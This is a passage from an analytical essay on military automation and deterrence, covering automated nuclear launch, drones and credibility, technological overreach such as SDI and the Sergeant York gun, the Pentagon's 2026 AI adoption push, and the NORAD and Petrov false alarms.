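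Yet leaders have given away launch authority before. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated it to military commanders in various circumstances. Perimeter did something similar. But only a system that overrules a living leader, rather than acting for a dead one, would solve the credibility problem de Gaulle raised. That problem is whether a living president would want to retaliate for an attack on Paris, not whether he could. No publicly known system takes that choice away from him.

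The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would come closer, but if the president can turn the system off, a rival may expect him to do so when the danger becomes real. If he can't, nobody can stop it after a false alarm. A hidden off switch would preserve both the threat and the president's control, but only until the rival suspected it existed.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) agree in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. They think a government would be more tempted if it expected an attack on its leadership, feared a rapid conventional defeat or was already losing a war. Full delegation therefore seems unlikely in general, but the governments most likely to try it would also have the least time to test it.

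### What people make of an automated threat

Since no government has openly tried this, Schwartz and Horowitz tested it with survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin warns the alliance not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether Britain should join in ignoring it.

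They then read a second version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. Half read that Putin would make the final decision, and the rest read that AI would launch automatically if Russian warning systems detected NATO's intervention. Both groups learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

The first sample, surveyed in September 2023, was 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. The explicit threat also reduced support for intervening from 54 to 45 per cent. Leaving the decision to a computer added to these effects, raising the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and the share of respondents strongly opposed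 to intervening from 10.9 to 20 per cent.

In February 2024, a second public sample of about 1,060 people read milder wording that left out who would make the final decision. They again found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to intervene was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 Members of Parliament. Each saw both explicit threats, in random order. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 after the human-controlled threat and 39.1 after the automated one. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, but the MPs were about 9 points less likely to support intervening when the threat was automated.

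So automation made the politicians more cautious without making the threat more believable to them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, though they didn't test either. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. If the first explanation is right, automation works more like a threat that leaves something to chance than like a binding commitment.

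The public's answers about accidents complicate the result. In the first sample, automation also raised the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO stayed out, by more than 13 points. In the inequality, *p* and *q* rose by about the same amount, which should have left deterrence no stronger. Schwartz and Horowitz think that the fear of an accident may itself encourage a target to back down. But that fear would be a good reason to back down only if Russia then switched the machine off, and the scenario included no assurance of that. MPs saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents.

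A cabinet may not behave like these respondents. An MP answering a questionnaire has no intelligence briefing, cannot consult allies, and won't face the consequences of the answer. In the experiment's scenario, British and American intelligence also confirmed Russia's threat, and such confirmation would be very hard to obtain in reality. The effects of 9 to 13 points, which Schwartz and Horowitz call modest, may therefore be larger than a real government could achieve. Explicit threats also had drawbacks. Compared with the vague warning, they made the British public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, although automation made no significant difference to either.

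### Do uncrewed forces signal weak resolve?

Automated launch concerns whether a state will carry out a threat when nobody wants to. Uncrewed weapons raise a related doubt about credibility, because a state can send them without risking its own people. The traditional view is that a signal is convincing when it requires a sacrifice a bluffer would not make. Schelling's example was the American garrison in West Berlin, which was too small to hold the city. Its value was that a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers, and a president could hardly have failed to respond. A squadron of drones in the garrison's place would not have had that effect.

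Zegart (2014) challenged the rule that costly signals are the most credible. She argued that armed drones can make a threat more convincing because they are cheap enough for a state to keep using. Suppose a dispute is worth 10 units to a state. If a ground campaign costs 8 units a year, the state's threat to fight on is believable for little more than a year. If a drone campaign costs half a unit a year, the threat is believable for 20 years. An enemy can hope to outlast the ground campaign, but probably not the drone campaign.

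Zegart's later research drew on surveys of 259 foreign military officers who attended American war colleges between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she concluded that drones offer staying power in long wars, certainty of precise punishment and a shift in how much each side stands to lose by fighting. The officers were experienced, but the surveys recorded what they believed would be persuasive, not whether governments actually gave in to threats. Her claim also covers only states with armed drones confronting states without them. Russia and Ukraine both use drones in large numbers and can inflict losses on each other, so neither has the one-sided advantage on which her argument depends.

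Whether an attack kills people can also affect the response. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports seven wargames with 28 participants who had military experience. Teams of three to five played US military planners helping a fictional ally. Each team had 30 minutes to respond after a hostile neighbour shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three lost a similar aircraft with a crew of four, all of whom died.

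All three teams that lost a crew recommended retaliatory strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts and moving flights away from the border. Seven games is a very small sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, random assignment would have given the crewed aircraft to exactly those three only one time in 35. Three of the four drone teams worried about looking weak but didn't think a machine was worth a strike.

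Real incidents mostly support the same conclusion. Lin-Greenberg notes that Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and Russia took no visible action. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth $130 million. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. The World (2022) says a wider war was avoided because the aircraft was a drone. That may be true, but Trump said he had called off air strikes only shortly before they were due.

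The United States said that in March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, released video and kept flying in the region, but took no military action.

The death of a crew increases the pressure to retaliate, but leaders do not always give in to it. When Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 in 1962 and killed its pilot, President Kennedy held back. When North Korea killed 31 Americans aboard a reconnaissance aircraft in 1969, President Nixon sent a large naval force but ordered no strikes. In each case retaliation risked a much larger war, and that risk may have outweighed the deaths. The same caution may partly explain American restraint over the Black Sea, where the other party was a nuclear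 power.

The restraint weakens credibility. If both sides know that a lost drone will bring only a protest, shooting one down becomes a low-risk way to harass an opponent or test its nerve. The owner may also send drones where it wouldn't send a pilot. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg about his book, reports that he expects drones to make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often small confrontations escalate. The loss of credibility also suggests that a government relying on drones to show commitment to an ally would do well to keep some people there too.

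### Showing a capability without giving it away

A threat deters only if the rival knows about it, but knowing about it may help the rival defeat it. This is less of a problem for missile submarines, because everyone can know that they exist and roughly what their missiles can do without knowing where they are. It is a much greater problem for a secret flaw in an enemy's network, because the enemy can repair the flaw as soon as it learns of it. Much military AI is more like the network flaw than the submarine. If a country shows how its software recognises a tank, its rival can start designing decoys.

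Suppose a state would lose 20 units in a war if it kept its new targeting software secret, and 50 if its rival had seen the software and prepared. If secrecy leaves a 30 per cent chance of war, the expected loss is 6. Revealing the software is worthwhile only if it brings the chance of war below 12 per cent, since 12 per cent of 50 is also 6. A government therefore has reason to reveal the software if it thinks war can be prevented, and to hide it if it thinks war is coming anyway. But a state that hides its software could lead its rival to underestimate it, or to suspect that it is preparing to attack.

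States can try to show what a system can do without revealing how it works, for example by hitting many targets in an exercise or a small war. But a system's good performance against one enemy proves little about how it will do against another, and software can change within weeks. AI Frontiers expects governments to hide what their systems can do, so opposing systems may first meet in an actual conflict. Each government would then learn only during the fighting which of its assumptions about the other were wrong.

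Automated launch is even harder to prove, because the state has to show that nobody could stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz think states are highly unlikely to share the source code, for fear that an enemy would find a weakness in it. Even with the code, the enemy couldn't be sure that it was the version in use, or that nobody was standing by to cut the power. A government could stake its reputation on a public announcement, and the rival's spies might confirm it. But if automation helps in bargaining, a government has a motive to claim it has automated when it hasn't.

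The bluff may not need to be very convincing. If a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the machine exists and would certainly fire, it faces a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war if it crosses the line. That is ten times the risk that was enough to win the island in the earlier example. The attempt at binding has become a threat that leaves something to chance, and the chance comes from the rival's uncertainty about the machine. But a rival that fears a mistaken launch is also closer to the point where it would rather strike first.

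## Technological overreach in military programmes

A government that exaggerates what its weapons can do may mislead itself as well as its rival. Technological overreach takes three forms. A government overpromises when it stakes a policy on a system that nobody knows how to build. It fields a system prematurely when engineers can build it but tests have not shown it to be reliable. It adopts a tool before its forces are ready when the tool works but the people using it lack training or doctrine (the agreed principles for how a force fights).

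Any ambitious project may fail, and a laboratory that spends $50 million to learn that an idea does not work has done its job. This ordinary technical risk becomes overreach when a government commits itself to a technology before there is enough evidence that it works, for instance by ordering in bulk, retiring the old weapon or building a war plan around the new one. One test is what would happen if the technology failed tomorrow. The risk is ordinary if the sponsor would lose only research money, but it is overreach if an army division would lose its protection against helicopters.

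### The shield nobody could test

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, using sensors and weapons on the ground and in space. Computers would have to detect the launch, work out trajectories, tell warheads from decoys, assign each target to a weapon and check whether the shot had worked.

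In 1985 David Parnas resigned from the panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software. He had no objection to military work, and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

His argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. An engineer who tests a bridge with ten lorries and then with twenty learns something about how it would carry fifteen, because small changes in load produce small changes in strain. In software, changing one digit can make a program behave entirely differently. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has about a trillion possible combinations, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take 35 years.

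Programmers deal with software errors by running the software under realistic conditions and fixing what breaks. Parnas mentions debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. This approach was impossible for SDI because the United States could not stage a full Soviet attack as a rehearsal, and Soviet designers could change their warheads and decoys before a real one. The attack might also disable parts of the network, and nobody could predict which ones. The battle would be over too quickly for anyone to fix a fault.

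A program that has never been tried in war may still work, and Parnas claimed only that nobody could be confident that it would. In *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, Halpern (2005) disputes his low opinion of software, arguing that once people have some real-world experience with a program, it is usually one of the most dependable parts of a project because it reacts consistently to the same inputs. But SDI's software could never have been tested by that kind of experience, and consistent reactions to the same inputs give little assurance about decoys that no one has seen before. Halpern also concedes that revising a program returns it to its unreliable, pre-release condition.

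The lack of confidence in the shield mattered almost as much for deterrence as failure would have. *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986) pointed out that an untrustworthy shield would not allow the United States to abandon deterrence. Soviet planners, however, would have had to allow for the chance that it worked, so an untestable defence could alarm a rival without reassuring its owner. The United States spent roughly $30 billion on SDI in about a decade and never deployed the shield. In 1993 the Clinton administration redirected the programme, mainly towards defence against shorter-range missiles.

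Strategic Computing, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA also began in 1983, is a milder case. DARPA promised a vehicle that would drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for aircraft carriers, all of which depended on breakthroughs in machine vision, speech and reasoning. It spent about $1 billion over ten years. The vehicle became able to follow roads at low speed, but the programme did not achieve the broader machine intelligence it sought, and DARPA cut much of the AI work in the late 1980s. The agency overpromised, but no unit relied on the vehicle in war, so most of the loss was ordinary research risk. DARPA had more success with a modest tool, the logistics planner DART, which helped move American forces for the 1991 Gulf War.

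Parnas's argument applies less to systems that can fail often and cheaply. Ukrainian units can fly target-locking drones thousands of times and learn from each miss. The argument applies far better to nuclear warning, where, as Horowitz notes, developers would have to train an algorithm on simulated attacks because there is no large set of real ones.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was a far more ordinary machine than SDI. It was an armoured vehicle with twin 40-millimetre guns, a radar and a computer, designed to protect American troops from Soviet helicopters. The Army planned to buy 614 for $4.04 billion. According to *Sergeant York* (1986), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), the Army hoped to have the gun in service within six and a half years by starting production before finishing development. It thought this was safe because the main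 parts came from proven weapons.

The table follows the programme using dates and results from GAO, which also described the early tests in separate GAO testimony.

| Date | Test or decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June–November 1980 | Two competing prototypes | Both show numerous shortcomings |
| May 1981 | Army chooses Ford Aerospace | Contract includes three fixed-price production options |
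| November 1981–January 1982 | Check on earlier faults | Faults remain |
| Early 1982 | Seven-month reliability test | Army cancels it because the prototype is unfit to test |
| May 1982 | First production option | Army orders 50 guns, and 96 more the next year |
| December 1984–May 1985 | Test against the contract | Gun meets 141 of 163 specifications |
| April–June 1985 | Test in simulated battle | Pentagon's testing office finds it ineffective |
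| August 1985 | Cancellation | Ford has delivered 64 guns |

The gun met about 86 per cent of its specifications but could not do its job. Time reported that its radar could not detect even hovering helicopters, that the computer meant to coordinate its parts never worked properly, and that its auxiliary power unit was a target for heat-seeking missiles. Ford's warranty was unusually generous, but it covered only the specifications, so the company had no duty to supply a gun that worked in battle.

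The Army knew about the guns' problems when it ordered them. Its production options fell due on fixed dates, regardless of test results, and officials did not want to lose the good prices. Few people outside the project saw enough of it to object. The Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion by the time the gun was cancelled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985). Even as he cancelled it, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger defended deciding on production before testing was finished. He said that finishing the tests first was "a luxury of time" that the country did not have.

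Some of the evidence supports him. GAO found that costs had stayed under control and that the gun would have entered service after ten years if it had not been cancelled, compared with an average of 12 for seven other major Army weapons. The Army's own evaluators thought it significantly better than the weapon it was to replace. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the head of the testing office wrote of "significant" limitations in the final test's live firing, which used remote-controlled aircraft as targets. But the haste did not give troops a working gun any sooner. The Army still faced Soviet helicopters and had to start again. The Federation of American Scientists' page *M247 Sergeant York DIVAD* lists the gun among four successive air-defence systems that the Army cancelled over three decades, at a total cost of more than $6.7 billion.

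### Losing control of what works

Even a country that avoids all these mistakes can become less safe by pursuing technological superiority. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argues this in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He accepts that superiority strengthens deterrence, but deterrence discourages attacks, not accidents. New technologies also spread quickly to other armed forces, many of which spend less on safety. He therefore expects the pursuit of superiority to bring more accidents, sabotage and unplanned interactions between systems.

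One country's care is not enough. If five armed forces each have a 2 per cent annual chance of a serious accident that crosses borders, the chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 9.6 per cent. If the most careful of them halves its own risk, the total falls only to about 8.7 per cent. This is why Danzig wants the United States to help its opponents control their technology, through reporting systems and shared emergency plans. He also wants designers to build in ways of recovering from failure, because adding them after everyone depends on a system is very expensive and may be impossible.

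Danzig admits that nobody can reliably estimate these risks, which makes it hard to say how much superiority a country should give up to reduce them. He also thinks keeping people "in the loop" offers little and declining benefit. One counterexample is the 1983 false alarm that Petrov caught, though he had minutes to think and software may leave his successors less time.

Whether people catch a machine's errors depends on how much they trust it. Horowitz describes three stages of trust in a new technology. At first, users overestimate the technology and are prone to automation bias. He attributes Patriot missile crews' shooting down of friendly aircraft in 2003 to this bias. Users then become disappointed and, as the technology keeps improving, trust it less than they should. With enough experience, their trust comes to match the technology's performance, which he calls calibration.

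Trusting a new technology too little can also be deadly. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals kept their soldiers on familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, and the delay probably hurt the army's performance. Similarly, a commander who ignores a good warning algorithm may fail to learn that an alert is false. Early accidents can also turn a bureaucracy against a whole technology, including the parts that work, so anyone who wants armed forces to benefit from AI has a reason to avoid fielding it badly.

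Horowitz recognises that not every technology follows this path, and that a little excess doubt might be useful in systems that detect nuclear attacks. His main remedy is training, because people who know a little about AI tend to be the most overconfident. A harder problem is that crews need time with a stable product to learn how far to trust it. A crew may spend a year learning when to doubt one model, and then the supplier replaces it with another that makes different mistakes.

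### The Pentagon's case for speed

American policy is now to replace military AI models frequently. In an AI strategy memo issued on 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since 2025) called for suppliers' newest models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying them (Department of War, 2026).

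The memo launches seven "pace-setting projects". Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology developers to try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to the steps leading to a strike. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about foreign technology into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil gives commercial models to the department's three million personnel, and Enterprise Agents automates office work. The seventh, Project Grant, concerns deterrence directly and would replace "static postures" with "dynamic pressure", a phrase the memo does not explain. Constantly changing pressure might unsettle a rival, but it could also make the benefits of restraint harder for the rival to see.

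Hegseth reasons that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so the side that learns fastest will win. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

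The Navy later adopted the same ranking of risks in a strategy signed by Acting Secretary Hung Cao, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The strategy's main measure is the time between capturing new data and producing a military effect. The Navy also wants language models and AI agents running on warships, where they must keep working when an enemy cuts communications. GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, about half of its intended users. That growth is remarkable, but it doesn't show how often the answers were right or how many users could tell.

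There is a good case for fielding military AI quickly. Soldiers already rely on imperfect tools and tired colleagues, so a new system should be compared with what they have now. Software also improves through use, and an enemy who updates its drones every few weeks will outpace a military that takes 12 years to buy a system. If a counter-drone system would save five soldiers a month, delaying it for six months of testing would lead to 30 more deaths. If the system had a one-in-ten chance of a hidden fault that would kill 50 people, testing would prevent five deaths on average, so it would be better to field the system at once.

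If the same fault could start a wider war and kill 5,000 people, testing would save 500 lives on average and be worth the six-month delay. These numbers are invented, and the benefit depends on testing finding the fault. But whether delay is worse than error depends on the worst thing a system can do, so no general ranking of the two can be right. The January memo does not distinguish between systems in this way. Hegseth's later order on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September, is more careful. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the order tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. It allows temporary approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk.

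Abou-Elias and Hartung argue in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the Pentagon's AI strategy wrongly measures success by how fast units adopt technology, and that it gives no detailed guidance on the laws of war. They place it in a long line of supposed technological miracles. In Vietnam, the Viet Cong used simple countermeasures against the American "electronic battlefield" of sensors, which did not turn the war. In the 1991 Gulf War, contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb would destroy one target, but auditors found that aircraft delivered an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target destroyed.

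They overstate the first point slightly, since Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact". Their historical examples are more convincing. The sensors and guided bombs worked to some degree, but commanders expected more from them than they could deliver against an enemy who adapted or a target that was hard to hit. Supplying new models faster would not by itself have corrected those expectations.

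The 30-day rule also faces practical limits. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), by a serving Navy officer, found that all three services routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks. The new board can clear obstacles one at a time, but it does not create a standing route to approval. Courtney proposes levels of certification that the services would accept from one another. At present, if the Air Force certifies an AI system that predicts engine faults, the Navy does not even have to look at the evidence before starting its own tests.

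### Testing, review and withdrawal

American law and policy already contain most of the checks that would catch overreach. The order in which they apply is easiest to follow for a single weapon, such as a drone that searches an area and attacks the vehicles it identifies as enemy tanks without further human approval.

The drone first needs approval under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve a weapon like this one before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including certain defensive ones that operators supervise, and a senior official can waive it in an urgent military need. The directive does not cover decision-support systems such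 as Maven, because they are not weapons.

Engineers then test the drone against its specifications. Courtney explains that Pentagon guidance requires AI to be tested on data that the contractor did not use in training. Otherwise a model could score well by memorising the pictures.

Operational testing comes next, with ordinary soldiers using the drone in bad weather and against jamming and decoys. Testers need about 300 trials without a serious failure to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 100. If a new model arrives every 30 days and the count restarts, they must run ten trials a day to support even that modest claim. Results from the old model may carry over if little has changed, but Parnas showed that a small change in software may cause a large change in what it does. The directive calls for renewed testing when machine learning changes how a weapon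 operates.

Congress made operational testing harder to skip in 1983, when it created the independent office that later judged the Sergeant York. By law, a major weapon cannot enter full production until the office's director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether they showed the weapon to be effective and suitable for combat. The law allows small early batches, which is how the Army acquired dozens of Sergeant Yorks. It also suits software poorly, because software can reach a million users without a manufacturing stage.

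Both of these checks are under strain. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the testing office from 94 staff to 46, saying that some of its work was redundant. The office's duty to report is set by statute, so his Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it, and Courtney's paper of April 2026 still treats the office's manual as the standard for testing AI. But unless the office has rehired since, about half as many people must now examine a growing number of systems. Congress added some protection in its defence act for fiscal 2026, which ordered a team to set testing procedures and performance standards for AI models across the department.

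Directive 3000.09 is less secure because it is only a policy. In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That deadline passed in September. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version, so the 2023 text probably still applies.

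The lack of an announcement is weak evidence, however. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without telling the public, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that fast wars may require completely autonomous ones. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Officials and outsiders also disagree about the directive's definitions, which determine which weapons get a senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions.

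If the drone passes, a careful force releases it in stages. One trained unit first uses it in a limited area against a few types of target, and the force widens its use only if the results remain good. Doctrine and training also have to catch up at this stage. The September counter-drone order rightly requires that operators be able to use a system lawfully and safely before its delivery counts as a success. Hegseth's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command might help if it trains people as well as buying machines, but its stated purpose is to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The command was still taking shape in December, when Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported on the next steps.

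Updates need the same treatment as the original release. Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 treat AI-written code as unverified and require a person to approve AI-made changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules also tie operational evaluation to continuous software delivery and call for early test planning, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. This could suit AI better than one large test at the end, provided a bad result can stop a release.

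The drone also needs a fallback mode for when it loses its link or cannot identify a vehicle with enough confidence. It might return to base, or hold fire until an operator answers. People need a fallback too, which means practising the job without the machine. Hegseth's January memo works against this by ordering a funding review for exercises that do not meaningfully include AI, so a commander who spends a week rehearsing with paper maps may have to defend the budget for it.

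Withdrawing a system after it fails is the hardest step, because by then careers and contracts depend on it. It helps to decide in advance how many wrong identifications will ground a drone, who will give the order, and what the unit will use instead. If the Army had tied its orders for Sergeant York guns to test results instead of dates, the failed check of January 1982 could have stopped production before the first gun was built.

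## False alarms, mistaken targets and misplaced trust in machines

Even a well-tested system will sometimes be wrong, and the consequences depend on the people using it. One side can start an unwanted escalation on its own if a sensor or computer reports an attack that is not happening and a crew believes the report or has orders to act before checking it. The crew may fire on people who were no threat. Even if the crew only takes precautions, such as starting bomber engines, a rival who sees them may react in turn.

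### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado, collected data from the warning satellites and radars. It sent its analysis to the Pentagon, to a reserve command post in Maryland and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Test software simulating such an attack had somehow entered the live system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded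 their planes. Six minutes later, satellites still showed no missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate.

The Archive's title comes from a story that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. and came within a minute of calling the president. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the 1979 alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The story may be about a different alarm in June 1980, which did begin in the middle of the night.

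Nobody established exactly what went wrong in 1979. NORAD's commander told the head of the Air Force that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, which might have been human error, computer error or both (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD has since built a test facility away from Cheyenne Mountain.

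The 1980 alarms came from a computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, explains that the failing chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the reserve post's showed 9,000 for about six seconds. Nobody acted.

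The next alarm, on 3 June, lasted half an hour. The table is based mainly on Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which combines several official accounts that do not fully agree.

| Minutes after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends crews to their bombers and tankers to start engines |
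| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 4 | SAC's screen has cleared; crews stop their engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a conference of the command posts |
| 15 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 24 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders |
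| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD's own screens never showed the false numbers, and its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else. At one point the Pentagon's screen indicated that 220 missiles had already landed. SAC and the Pentagon did have some data directly from the sensors, and it showed nothing. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and each post was seeing something different.

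SAC started its aircraft engines anyway because its duty officer had instructions to do so on any sign of attack. Bombers caught on the ground would have only minutes to escape. The upgraded conference is harder to justify. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference automatically triggered other precautions, including the launch of a command aircraft.

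NORAD then ran the computer in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown admitted that a software correction made after the first alarm had failed to catch the second. He trusted the "human safeguards" but wanted to be sure that repeated false alarms would not cause someone to ignore a real one.

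Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had never been close to launching a nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the machine's errors at every step. But GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Podvig is less reassured than the senators by the people involved, because they kept working through their checklists despite having evidence in front of them that there was no attack. He asks what would have happened if the screen had shown a sophisticated algorithm's assessment instead of random numbers, and NORAD had been unable to explain how the algorithm had reached it when the others called.

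### Petrov and the five missiles

Sunlight reflecting off high clouds into a satellite's infrared sensors probably caused the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked this out from the positions of the sun and the satellite. Cosmos 1382 monitored American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of its sensors. That night the satellite, the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up, and the warning system reported one launch, then another, and eventually five.

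Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that had to validate such warnings. He believed that the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, so five missiles made no sense to him. He also doubted the new satellite system, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. He reported a false alarm. By his account, the investigators later tried to blame him rather than admit that the system had entered service too early.

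Petrov's reasoning was sound, but it worked because the faulty system happened to report so few missiles. The simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979 was large, as Petrov would have expected a real one to be.

It is also doubtful that he prevented a war single-handedly. The alert may have gone to the General Staff automatically. Several higher command centres would have assessed it, and Soviet practice at the time was apparently to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. His decision is no less admirable for this, since he could not have known what his superiors would do with a confirmed warning.

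### What a single alarm is worth

An operator has good reason to doubt an alarm, because attacks are so rare that most alarms can be false even when the sensor is accurate. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. Over ten million days, the sensor would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give 9,999 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of its 10,989 alarms would be real.

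A second sensor makes it much easier to tell real attacks from false alarms if it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. Both sensors would detect about 980 of the attacks, but both would give a false alarm on only about 10 days, so when both sound an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 99 per cent. If only the first sounds an alarm, the chance falls to about one in 1,000.

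A second sensor helps much less if it shares a fault with the first. When every false alarm on the first also appears on the second, an alarm on both is still only about 9 per cent likely to be real. If just one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that also affects the second, the figure is about 49 per cent, compared with 99 per cent when the sensors share no faults.

American designers sought independent warnings by pairing heat-sensing satellites with radar. But the errors of 1979 and 1980 arose downstream of the sensors, in computers and communications. In June 1980 a single chip caused the alarms at both SAC and the Pentagon, which looked like two separate warnings. After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently dealt with its own false alarms by adding a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not dazzle both satellites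 at once.

Lowther and McGiffin's idea of requiring several algorithms to agree before an automated launch also depends on the algorithms failing independently. Algorithms with different designs could still make the same mistake if they learned from the same simulated attacks or received the same corrupted data.

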